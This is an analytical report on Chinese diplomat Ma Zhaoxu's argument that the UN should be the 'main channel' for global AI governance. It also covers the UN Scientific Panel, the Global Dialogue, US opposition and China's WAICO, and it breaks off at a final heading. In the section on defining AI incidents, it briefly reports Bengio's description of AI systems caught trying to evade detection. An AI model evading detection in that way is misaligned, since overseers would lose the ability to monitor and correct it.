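# Ma Zhaoxu's case for UN-centred global AI governance

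## Ma Zhaoxu's office and statements on AI

Diplomats use "global AI governance" to mean the rules, standards and institutions with which states try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. No single body is in charge of it. The United Nations, which has 193 member states, has a Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue open to every member. The G7 group of rich democracies and a series of summits that Britain began in 2023 have produced their own commitments. China's government wants the UN to lead this work as its "main channel" (主渠道), though in July 2026 it also founded an AI organisation in Shanghai. Ma Zhaoxu, China's Executive Vice Foreign Minister, has put the case for the UN to its officials, to the Security Council and to other governments since at least April 2024.

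Ma was born in Harbin in 1963, studied international relations at Peking University and joined the Foreign Ministry in 1987. He became its chief spokesman in 2009 and ambassador to Australia in 2013. He then spent more than three years at the UN, first as China's envoy in Geneva and then, from January 2018 to July 2019, as ambassador in New York. He returned to Beijing as a vice minister responsible for international organisations, international economic affairs and arms control, which may be how he came to handle UN talks on AI. Since January 2023 he has been the executive vice minister, running the ministry's daily business with the rank of a full minister.

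Ma was still vice foreign minister in late 2026. A news item of 26 January, *Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs Ma Zhaoxu* (2026), describes him as the vice minister in charge of daily diplomatic affairs, and China Daily's *G20 FM meeting ends without joint communique amid deep divisions* (2026) reports that he spoke for China as vice foreign minister at the G20 foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta on 30 and 31 October. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls him "Vice Foreign Minister" on many of its English pages, but uses "Deputy" in *Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with Co-Chair of Board of Trustees* (2026), from August. Both translate the same Chinese title (副部长) and refer to the same post.

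### What a vice minister's speech can show

A vice minister addressing a UN meeting states government policy, as the structure of Chinese officials' speeches makes fairly plain. *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025), the full text of a speech in New York on 25 September 2025, arranges China's view of AI under five principles. All five come from the Global Governance Initiative, President Xi Jinping's general proposal for reforming global governance, which was then less than a month old. In *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (Sun, 2026), a speech given eleven months later, the ministry's coordinator used four headings and credited them to Xi's keynote in Shanghai the month before. The first heading, on openness and innovation, matches the first point of Xi's speech as People's Daily (2026) printed it. Sun's speech followed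 the president's newer text but kept the phrase about the UN as "main channel".

The speeches are weak evidence of what Ma personally believes, because a vice minister who privately doubted that the UN could govern AI at all would have delivered the same lines. They are much better evidence of what the Chinese government wanted other governments to hear on a given date, so a change in a stock phrase can be worth noticing. Speeches of principle seldom show what China would accept in a negotiation.

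Some records are closer to Ma's own words than others. A full text gives the speech sentence by sentence, as the ministry chose to publish it, while a readout is the ministry's short summary of what an official said, mostly in reported speech. The ministry published both for the speech of 25 September 2025, so they can be compared.

The readout, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025), carries the date 26 September and is less than half as long as the full text, which followed on 30 September. The five principles are there, and so is "main channel". Several other things are missing:

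- Ma's remark that AI governance "cannot become the exclusive purview of wealthy nations";
- his objection to stretching the concept of national security too far;
- his praise for António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General;
- his undertaking that China would help to carry out the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024.

The readout replaces that commitment from Ma with a general call for countries to take real action. It also omits China's 2023 initiative on AI, so anyone who read only the readout would conclude that Ma had based his whole case on Xi's newer proposal.

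The absence of a phrase from a readout is therefore weak evidence that Ma didn't say it. The presence of a phrase is better evidence, since "main channel" appears in both versions, but the exact wording is less reliable. In the full text, Ma wanted to keep AI from becoming "an instrument of hegemony". In the ministry's readout, he urged countries to oppose its use as a tool to *maintain* hegemony, which implies that someone already has it. The difference may only reflect a translator's choice. English versions of the same Chinese speech can differ from the opening line. In the ministry's version of *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026) greeted the audience in "an ancient capital of China", while the version on a Fudan University site says an ancient city.

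### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Ma cites the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China issued in October 2023, more often than any other document, and has referred to it at least four times. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, is a short, non-binding statement of principles with a preamble and eleven points.

Much of China's position could appear in another government's AI principles. It holds that AI should serve human well-being and help with problems such as climate change and biodiversity loss. Developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, improve the accuracy of their data, and keep AI under human control at all times. China calls for a system of testing and assessment based on risk level, with different rules for different categories of AI system. It also addresses personal data, discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality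 or sex, ethical review, and the use of AI to guard against AI risks. On military uses, China asks all states, especially the major powers, to act with caution and responsibility, but it proposes no ban or numerical limit.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is more pointed about relations between states. It says that anyone who supplies AI products or services to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. China opposes using a lead in AI to manipulate public opinion abroad, spread false information or interfere in another country's internal affairs and social system. The ministry says every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. It also objects to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, to technological monopolies, and to unilateral coercive measures that cut the global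 AI supply chain. It does not name any country as the offender.

The ninth point sets out a procedure based on broad participation, consensus and gradual progress, with full respect for differences in national policy and practice. Respecting those differences would make it hard to agree on strict common rules. Under the preamble, companies, research institutes, civil groups and individual citizens are also welcome to take part, alongside governments and international organisations.

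The UN is mentioned only in the eleventh and final point. Under that point, developing countries should have more representation and a stronger voice in AI governance, and should receive help to close the gap in technology and in the capacity to govern it. In the closing sentence, China actively supports *discussing*, within the UN framework, the creation of an international AI governance institution to coordinate major questions of AI development, security and governance. The sentence gives the institution no other function and leaves open whether it could inspect laboratories or bind its members, and how states would vote in it.

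The phrase "main channel" does not occur in the initiative either. Chinese officials took it up afterwards, and it then entered formal documents through the declaration and the action plan from the World AI Conferences in Shanghai in 2024 and 2025. Ma's version of the position is thus broader than the text he bases it on. The initiative supports talks about one new institution under the UN, while Ma wants the UN to have the leading role across the whole field.

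### The statements on record, April 2024 to September 2025

Six statements by Ma on AI governance are on record. He made two on the same day in Shanghai in July 2025 and two on consecutive days in New York that September.

| Date | Occasion | Audience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 April 2024 | First meeting with Amandeep Singh Gill, on a visit to China | Gill, the UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology |
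| 12 May 2025 | Workshop on AI capacity building, Tsinghua University, Beijing | Workshop participants |
| 26 July 2025 | High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, Shanghai | Participants in the meeting |
| 26 July 2025 | Second meeting with Gill, Shanghai | Gill, by then Under-Secretary-General and Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| 24 September 2025 | High-level meeting on AI and international peace and security, New York | The UN Security Council |
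| 25 September 2025 | Launch of the Global Dialogue, New York | UN member states and other participants |

"Capacity building", the subject of the Tsinghua workshop, means help with training, infrastructure and skills so that poorer countries can develop and use AI.

The "main channel" phrase already appears in the earliest of the six, the readout that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) issued after Ma's first meeting with Gill. Assistant Foreign Minister Miao Deyu met Gill separately the same day, and the ministry mentioned the Global Digital Compact, then five months from adoption, only in connection with Miao. Ma seems to have given China's general position and left the compact, still under negotiation, to Miao. According to the ministry, Gill thanked China for supporting the UN and praised its role in AI governance. This is the host government's summary of a UN official's remarks,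 so it carries less weight than a UN account of the meeting would.

That meeting and the Tsinghua workshop were thirteen months apart. No statement by Ma on the subject has surfaced from 2023, when China issued its initiative, or from late 2024, just after UN members adopted the compact. He may well have made some, since a vice minister receives many visitors and the press reports few of the conversations. Ma had adopted the phrase by April 2024 and may have used it earlier.

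The wording differs between two summaries of Ma's remarks on 26 July 2025, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted in the same minute. *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2025) reports that Ma's Shanghai speech supported the UN in "playing the core role". *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with U.N. Under-Secretary-General* (2025) again uses "main channel" in its account of his conversation with Gill. The difference is weak evidence of two policies, because the ministry condensed Ma's speech freely in September and he may have used both expressions on both occasions.

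Ma gave the two New York speeches during the week when heads of government and ministers gather for the UN General Assembly, and they had the widest audience of the six. At the Security Council he spoke for China, one of the five permanent members. *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is a readout that paraphrases Ma's remarks, as are the ministry's records of the two Gill meetings and the Shanghai speech. The speech he gave the following day is available in full, so it is the best source for direct quotations.

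### Who carried the message in 2026

No statement by Ma on the UN's role in AI has surfaced from 2026, although he made other public appearances that year. In the January news item, he discusses trade rules and China's opening to foreign business. In May he opened a meeting of senior officials from the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, according to SUFE's *Senior Officials Advance Trade, Connectivity, Innovation and Development Agenda* (2026). At the G20 meeting in October, he spoke about international security, energy and supply chains. China Daily's report of that speech does not mention AI, nor does the ministry's Chinese readout, reproduced in TMTPost's *外交部副部长马朝旭出席二十国集团外长会*. Neither is a full text, so Ma may still have raised the subject.

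Ma visited the United States on 22 and 23 July and met a number of senior officials, according to China Daily's *Vice-foreign minister visits US, meets senior officials* (2026). The next day, Bloomberg asked the Foreign Ministry whether the visit would advance cooperation on AI. Lin Jian, a ministry spokesman, replied that AI was a major question facing the whole international community and that China was ready to work with the United States to carry out what the two presidents had agreed on it. According to Sina's report of his answer, *马朝旭访美 是否将推动中美人工智能领域合作？* (2026), Lin did not mention the UN or say whether Ma had discussed AI with US officials.

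Other officials, including one from outside the Foreign Ministry, also made the case for the UN. In April Li Song, China's envoy to the UN bodies in Vienna, used the "main channel" phrase at an energy and climate forum there (Xinhua, *Envoy*, 2026). In May Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN in New York, told a group of states that favour cooperation on capacity building that global governance had to keep pace with the technology (Fu, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2026). Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, told a meeting at UN headquarters that China was promoting AI governance within the UN framework (Zhang, *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI*, 2026).

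Jia Guide, China's permanent representative in Geneva, spoke for China when the Global Dialogue held its first session there in July 2026. Ma had spoken at the forum's launch ten months earlier. Jia called on all parties to uphold the UN's role as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Liu Bin, another ministry official, also spoke for China on AI governance that year.

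Place and rank probably explain most of Ma's absence from the 2026 record. Ambassadors give the routine speeches at the UN, and a vice minister flies in when other governments send ministers. The ministry also has an official, Sun, who works only on AI. Ma's absence is therefore poor evidence that he was no longer responsible for AI or that the policy had changed. When Sun spoke in Xi'an in August 2026, before the UN's Deputy Secretary-General, he asked for "equal participation, equal decision-making, and equal benefits" for all countries. The ministry's readout of Ma's September 2025 speech had listed the same three demands in the same order.

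## Why Ma says the United Nations should lead

Ma made his fullest case for the UN in New York on 25 September 2025, at the launch of the Global Dialogue. He built the speech around the five principles of the Global Governance Initiative, some of which require much more of other governments than the rest.

### Five principles and four points

Ma's first reason is sovereign equality. He held that all countries, whatever their size, strength or wealth, have "the right to AI development" and should take part in the decisions and share the results as equals. A government that accepted this could hardly defend rules that a few rich states write and everyone else has to follow.

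Ma's second principle is the international rule of law, under which states should uphold the UN Charter and stop defining national security too broadly. Ma named no country, but the complaint fits US limits on sales of advanced chips to China.

The phrase "main channel" comes from Ma's third principle, multilateralism. Under this principle, he asked states to coordinate their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards to "gradually" build a framework with broad consensus. He didn't set a date or say which subject to start with.

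Ma's fourth principle is a people-centred approach. He said AI should advance human civilisation in a way that lets all *countries* share its benefits and drive their own development. He did not mention anything an individual could claim against a government or a company, so any state could say it meets this principle.

The fifth principle, real actions, consists mostly of promises by China. Ma promised that China would carry out the Global Digital Compact and the General Assembly's July 2024 resolution on capacity building, which China had sponsored.

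Ma had made four points at the Security Council the day before. The fullest account is the United Nations' transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), which speech-recognition software produced, apparently from the interpreter's English. It is not an official record and garbles several speakers' names, so its wording is less reliable than the full text of the next day's speech.

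Ma began with ethics, calling for respect for human dignity and rights and for "accountability mechanisms". He then attacked technology barriers, more sharply than in anything he said the next day. He opposed decoupling, cutting supply chains, drawing ideological lines and building "high fences around a small yard". The last phrase comes from Biden administration officials, who used it to describe their own export controls.

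Ma wanted military AI to stay under human control and asked states to prevent "lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention". He urged the major powers to avoid an arms race and urged the Council to watch for misuse by terrorists and criminal networks. His fourth point, on governance, included China's support for the UN's role.

Ma was more cautious on autonomous weapons than Guterres, who had asked the same meeting for a legally binding ban by 2026. Ma did not mention a treaty. His wording might also not cover a weapon that picks its own targets after a person has launched it, depending on what counts as intervention. In its readout, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs kept a general line about peaceful use and control but left out his reference to autonomous weapons.

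### From equal rights to the UN

In both speeches Ma listed his positions without deriving one from another. The argument below draws on those speeches and on the one he gave in Shanghai in July 2025.

1. AI affects every state. Ma states this: in Shanghai Ma cited the 2023 initiative for the view that governing AI "bears on the future of humanity" and is a task for all countries.
2. Every state has an equal right to develop AI and to help decide its rules. Ma states this too, under sovereign equality.
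3. States should make the rules in a place where everyone with that right has a seat. Ma doesn't say this, but the argument needs it.
4. The UN includes nearly every state, and no club of selected states does. Ma leaves this unsaid as well, though nobody disputes it.
5. So the UN should be the main place for making the rules. Ma states the conclusion, as something that China supports.

Ma's argument depends most on its third step. Political theorists defend a similar idea for individuals, the "all-affected principle", which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Ma applies this idea to states, which can produce odd results. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, and a government's seat does little for citizens who have no say over their government. Ma's defenders could answer that no working forum gives individuals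 a vote on AI, and that 193 governments represent far more people than seven do.

The inference from the fourth step to the conclusion is weaker. Near-universal membership allows almost every state to take part, but a body that includes every state may still fail to agree on rules or apply them. The same reasoning would also support a new organisation that every state could join.

Ma has another reason for preferring the UN. In Shanghai he complained that unilateralism, hegemonism and protectionism were damaging the "U.N.-centered international system", then in its eightieth year. On this view, AI is one more field in which states should defend the existing order, though the same reasoning would apply to trade or the oceans.

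Ma also kept the demand in the 2023 initiative that common rules respect each country's own policies, which restricts what the UN could do as leader. Governments could still agree on shared terms, technical standards and training, but they seem much less likely to agree on a limit that one of the leading AI powers dislikes.

### What "main channel" commits China to

The English wording of Ma's support for the UN has varied. In a seventh statement, a September 2024 video address to a Shanghai workshop that China hosted jointly with the UN, he spoke of the UN's "leading role" (Ma, 2024, *Enhancing AI Capacity Building and Promoting Fair and Inclusive Global AI Governance*).

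| Date | Occasion | Type of record | Wording in English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | First meeting with Gill | Readout | "a main channel" |
| September 2024 | Video address, Shanghai | Full text | "the leading role" |
| July 2025 | Speech in Shanghai | Full text | "the main channel" |
| July 2025 | Speech in Shanghai | Readout | "the core role" |
| July 2025 | Second meeting with Gill | Readout | "the main channel" |
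| 24 September 2025 | Security Council | Machine transcript | "a central role" |
| 24 September 2025 | Security Council | Readout | "the main channel" |
| 25 September 2025 | Launch of the Global Dialogue | Full text and readout | "the main channel" |

The change from "a main channel" to "the main channel" is weak evidence of a new policy, because Chinese has no articles and anyone translating 主渠道 has to choose one. The change looks like a bigger claim in English because "the" implies that there is only one main channel.

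"Core role" and "central role" don't seem to mark a different position either. For the Shanghai speech, the ministry used "main channel" in the full text and "core role" in the readout. In New York, the interpreter apparently said "central role", and the readout had "main channel". Other Chinese bodies vary the wording too. China's foreign aid agency, CIDCA (2024), told Gill that it supported a "central role" for the UN.

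Ma's speeches come with no official definition of "main channel". In *The United Nations as the “Main Channel” for Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026) take the phrase to mean that the UN connects scattered mechanisms and aligns their norms, with other bodies cooperating. The UN would not have exclusive control. They distinguish this role from that of a leader with strong regulatory powers, but want it to be broader than technical coordination.

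That definition fits Ma's statement in Shanghai that China's proposed new AI organisation would "complement" the UN's efforts. On this reading, China can support the main channel while founding other bodies, keeping its own domestic rules and rejecting any particular UN proposal. Boycotting UN talks on AI, or claiming that some other body ranks above the UN, would be hard to reconcile with the phrase. Ma has made firmer commitments elsewhere, such as his promise at the Security Council of 200 capacity-building programmes on AI and the digital economy for developing countries, which other governments can count.

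### Enforcement, verification and developers

Ma told neither New York audience who would check that states kept an agreement, or what would happen to a state that broke one. He wanted the responsibilities of "relevant stakeholders" spelled out, but named no duty for a company that trains an AI model. China's 2023 initiative does call for risk-based testing, but Ma did not repeat that call in New York.

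A short diplomatic speech has to leave much out, but other speakers at the same Council meeting addressed these subjects. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told members that countries may not trust each other and so need agreements they can verify. Panama's foreign minister asked for independent audits of AI systems and more public scrutiny of the companies behind them.

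In *Framing AI at the UN*, a study from the University of Lodz in Poland, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) looked at Chinese diplomats' language more widely. They collected 794 speeches in Chinese, all from 2024 and 2025, from the website of China's mission to the UN. Using the text-analysis program MAXQDA, they coded passages under seven themes: development, society, economy, governance, AI, security, and hegemony and the West. They then counted how often two themes fell in the same passage.

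AI accounted for 322 of 8,451 coded segments (3.8%) and overlapped with other themes 412 times. Of those overlaps, 165 were with development, 121 with governance, 54 with security and only 7 with hegemony and the West. By this count, Ma's warning about AI as an instrument of hegemony was unusual, although coders may have missed criticism that names nobody.

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło conclude that China is deliberately vague. They argue that terms such as "fairness" and "people-centred" attract a broad coalition without committing China to legal standards or enforcement. They also find that Chinese diplomats avoid discussing surveillance and data governance.

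The counts are good evidence that Chinese diplomats talk about AI mainly in connection with development. They can't show that the vagueness is deliberate or, without a comparison group, that China is vaguer than other states. The coding scheme had no theme for enforcement, surveillance or data, so the counts don't test the finding about omissions, which is based on the two researchers' own reading of the speeches. On enforcement at least, that finding is consistent with what Ma said in New York.

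Ma's phrase "main channel" leaves room for other channels, so they go too far in his case when they write that China presents the UN as the *only* legitimate place for making rules. Foreign Minister Wang Yi came closer to that position in September 2024, when, in their translation, he spoke of "one set of rules in the world" with the UN at its core.

### Equal votes and unequal power

Equal votes would give most states little influence over the most advanced AI. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told the Security Council that a handful of companies in a few countries build the leading models. Sierra Leone has the same vote in the General Assembly as the United States, but the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, so it cannot order a company to stop training a model.

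Sierra Leone's foreign minister drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He argued that a few countries and companies hold so much power over everyone else that the world needs a global framework to limit the harm. This is probably Ma's best reply, because small states have little influence over AI developers anywhere but can at least act together in a universal forum.

UN texts can also have effects without being binding. Jiang and Jiang report that Colombia's constitutional court cited the ethics recommendation of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, when it ruled on judges' use of generative AI. Eight organisations, including Microsoft and Lenovo, have pledged to follow the same recommendation. These effects are modest and fall far short of limiting what developers may build.

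Jiang and Jiang support the main-channel policy, so their doubts about it carry more weight. They concede that most of the UN's tools for governing AI are soft, that the need for consensus keeps the UN from addressing sensitive subjects in depth, and that it depends on the cooperation of rich and technically advanced members.

Ma's remarks about the Security Council are also hard to reconcile with sovereign equality, which he put first among his principles the next day. According to the transcript, he called the Council's role in AI governance "indispensable". Five of the Council's fifteen members, including China, can veto its decisions, and Russia's delegate complained at the same meeting that Western states have too many of the seats.

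The contradiction may be smaller than it looks. In the ministry's readout, the Council is "duty-bound to assist" with AI governance, a weaker claim than "indispensable". Ma also gave it fairly narrow tasks, such as exploring the use of AI in peacekeeping and responding to misuse by terrorists. A defender could say the Council would deal with threats to peace while the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, handled everything else. Ma's argument also shares its inconsistency with the UN Charter, which has combined sovereign equality with the veto since 1945.

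This division of labour works better for civilian AI than for weapons. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly created, cover only non-military AI. If a permanent member of the Security Council misused military AI, it could veto the Council's response.

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło suspect that China may also favour the UN because developing countries have so many votes there. That would be an ordinary motive for a government and wouldn't make Ma's argument false. The motive would matter if the votes began to go against China, a possibility Ma has not discussed.

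### The American objection

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke right after Ma at the Security Council and said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control." Officials usually write such speeches in advance, so he was probably not replying to Ma specifically.

The end of Kratsios's sentence is uncertain. In the UN's transcript and its press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he objects to centralised control "in global governance of AI". Jiang and Jiang, citing NBC News, translate it as centralised control *and* global governance. If he said "and", he was rejecting global governance itself, and his later statements fit that reading better.

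Kratsios argued that heavy regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes governments more likely to use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He preferred to rely on the freedom of citizens, cooperation between statesmen and the sovereignty of nations. The United States would export complete packages of American AI technology, which its allies could use to build their own AI systems.

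Ma and Kratsios both appealed to sovereignty. For Ma, it gives every state an equal part in making common rules, while for Kratsios it is a reason to keep international bodies from making them. The charge of centralised control is overstated, because Ma asked for gradual consensus and respect for national policies and did not propose a world regulator. The American refusal is a bigger problem for his conclusion, because even though the United States is a UN member, the UN can have no say over American AI companies if its government won't cooperate.

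The United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, but its policy later changed, and the Trump administration's opposition had not softened by late September 2026. In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, rejected a global governance framework and proposed partnerships among free-market economies (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). A White House official said afterwards that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026).

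President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Guterres had called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks the same day. Kratsios repeated Trump's rejection at another Security Council meeting that week and added that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance, according to Anadolu's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. China, by contrast, did not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

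## The UN bodies Ma supports and China's new AI organisation

Ma supports the UN's new AI bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, through the Global Digital Compact. The panel reviews research, and the dialogue is a meeting that lasts at most two days a year. Neither can give orders to a government or a company, so they have much less power than President Trump suggested when he warned of a "globalist scheme". Ma also supports a new organisation in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose planned work overlaps with that of the UN bodies.

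### The Compact and the resolution on capacity building

UN member states adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider agreement on international cooperation. Jiang and Jiang, who work at Fudan University in Shanghai, list the international governance of AI among the Compact's five main objectives. The General Assembly decided in the Compact to create the Panel and the Dialogue, but settled the details only a year later. Member states also promised investment in digital public infrastructure. According to Jiang and Jiang, the Compact hardly covers military AI.

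In his Shanghai speech of July 2025, Ma counted the Compact as part of "a good basis" for a global framework. The European Union and the G7's digital ministers also welcomed the Compact, so the endorsement doesn't set China apart. His later promise to help carry it out committed China to fairly little, because the Compact's main decisions on AI created forums for discussion and put no limits on developers.

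China has more prestige at stake in General Assembly resolution 78/311, which it proposed and the Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 July 2024. The resolution asks UN bodies to do more to help countries, especially developing ones, build their capacity in AI. According to Jiang and Jiang, it supports a central, coordinating role for the UN in international development cooperation. That is a narrower subject than AI governance, so the resolution only partly supports Ma's claim that the UN should be the main channel.

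Ma cited the resolution alongside the Compact in both Shanghai and New York. China has followed up the resolution with an action plan, a group of supportive states set up with Zambia, and workshops run with the UN, of which Jiang and Jiang counted three. These activities don't show how much AI capacity any country has gained.

### How the Panel and the Dialogue work

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, sets out the rules for both bodies. The Assembly's record shows that states adopted it without a vote. Any member can request a vote, so the United States evidently chose not to, but that doesn't necessarily mean it supported the resolution. Four weeks later, Kratsios rejected "centralized control" of AI.

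The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so China and the United States can have at most two each. UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

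Each year the Panel summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can also publish thematic briefs, form working groups and consult outside experts. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear members' views. The resolution does not give the Panel the right to test AI models or demand data from companies.

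Jiang and Jiang report that a paper from RAND, an American research institute, recommended the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model. Governments approve that body's summaries for policymakers line by line. The AI panel's report needs no such approval, so its members can work faster and include findings that governments dislike. But governments may find it easier to ignore a report they have not approved.

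The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil groups. It meets once a year, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN event. Its subjects include safe AI systems, human rights, open-source software and the compatibility of countries' rules. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, who write a summary of the discussion. The resolution doesn't require states to approve the summary.

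The co-chairs of the second session, in New York in 2027, must also consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. Those understandings will feed into a review of the Compact during the Assembly's 2027–28 session, when states can also decide whether to continue the two bodies' terms of reference. Until then, the Secretary-General must support both bodies from existing UN resources, with voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations.

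Ma gave his Shanghai speech a month before this resolution and mentioned neither body, but his promise on the Compact covers them. Both bodies suit his stated position because every government can take part in the discussion without having to change its own policy.

### The first year

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue's first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Estonia's ambassador put attendance at nearly 4,000, according to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' machine transcript of the opening. Zhang (2026) reported in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* that the Panel presented its first report, which its members had completed in three months.

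Guterres told the opening session that the science carried three warnings:

- AI is spreading very fast, having reached a billion people in two years, and systems now act with less and less human oversight.
- A handful of companies and countries hold most of the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems.
- Falsehoods made with AI can persuade people as effectively as the truth.

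This was Guterres's summary, and he was arguing for more governance. The Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, so its own report may well be more reserved.

In Zhang's account, the session called for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of global governance. The resolution gives the Dialogue no procedure for adopting a position, so this probably describes what speakers generally said. Participants also wanted to move from abstract ethics to practical implementation, but Zhang reports no agreement on how to do it. At the opening, the Estonian co-chair had set the modest aim of understanding differences better and finding areas of agreement.

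In Geneva, Guterres asked companies to accept a child safety pledge, which would commit them to testing any AI system that children can access and to connecting children in distress with human help. He also said he would soon recommend a global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. Both proposals are voluntary for companies and governments.

On 24 November 2026 Guterres told the Security Council that states must use the Panel and the Dialogue to build effective cooperation. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he wanted them to agree on common baselines for frontier systems (the most advanced AI models), common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and the necessary safeguards. He had made almost the same request for common baselines and methods in July, so the first session had evidently not produced them.

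Guterres also wanted states to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. The Panel could gather evidence for such a framework and the Dialogue could discuss it, but neither has oversight powers. His proposal goes further than Ma's New York speeches, which did not cover verification.

### An example: defining AI incidents

At a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the Panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, also asked for ways to report incidents.

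The choice of definition would affect which cases are covered. Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, told the meeting about a July cyberattack on his company that involved an autonomous AI agent. A definition based on harm would probably cover that attack. It might leave out an AI system that its developer catches trying to evade detection, a behaviour Bengio described, because the system hasn't yet hurt anyone.

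Under the 2025 resolution, a definition could move through the UN in four steps.

1. The Panel sets up a working group, compares the definitions already in use and publishes a brief. The brief can show which events each definition would cover, but it can't tell states which one to adopt.
2. The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue in New York in 2027. Governments and companies discuss the definition under the heading of transparency and accountability, and the Dialogue's co-chairs note in their summary that one version has wide support.
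3. The co-chairs include that version in their consultations on "common understandings". Governments now negotiate over the wording, and one that dislikes it can probably keep it out, since the aim is agreement.
4. The General Assembly puts the definition into a resolution when it reviews the Compact in 2027–28.

The definition would still be a recommendation at that point, and no company would have to report anything. A binding rule would need national laws or a treaty. The UN can produce treaties, and Jiang and Jiang point to the convention against cybercrime that the Assembly adopted in December 2024. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States could stay out. The Panel and the Dialogue also couldn't take up incidents involving military AI.

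An agreed definition would still have some value. Legislators could copy it into national law and companies could adopt it voluntarily, which would make reports from different countries easier to compare.

A reporting system would also need an organisation to run it, and the UN has many candidates. Jiang and Jiang cite a UN survey from July 2025 that found 729 AI projects across 53 UN entities, up 79% in a year. They complain that responsibilities overlap and that no dedicated department coordinates the work, even though the UN has a new Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. They worry that UN bodies could compete with one another.

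Jiang and Jiang find a similar problem with treaties. The UN system already has binding agreements that might apply to AI, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, but no clear policy on how to use them. They accept that states can agree more easily if they start with civilian AI, but they think a consensus that stays limited to civilian AI could hold back governance as a whole. They want China to help the UN improve its mechanisms and coordinate other organisations better. China's government has also founded a new organisation.

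### What WAICO is for

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in Shanghai on the morning of 26 July 2025, and Ma explained it in his speech that afternoon. He gave it three goals:

- to deepen cooperation on innovation, by "connecting supply with demand" and removing barriers between countries;
- to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, partly by carrying out resolution 78/311 and China's own plan for capacity building;
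- to coordinate countries' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and so gradually form a global framework that most countries can accept.

Ma promised that WAICO would support the UN as the main channel and "complement the efforts of the U.N. and its relevant specialized agencies". WAICO's goals on innovation and capacity building fit that promise well, but its governance goal fits less easily, because two months later in New York Ma said states should carry out almost the same task with the UN as the main channel. He did not explain how WAICO and the UN would divide the work.

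Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported that Ma said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines. The full text of his speech contains no such remark, though he may have made it elsewhere.

### The agreement of July 2026

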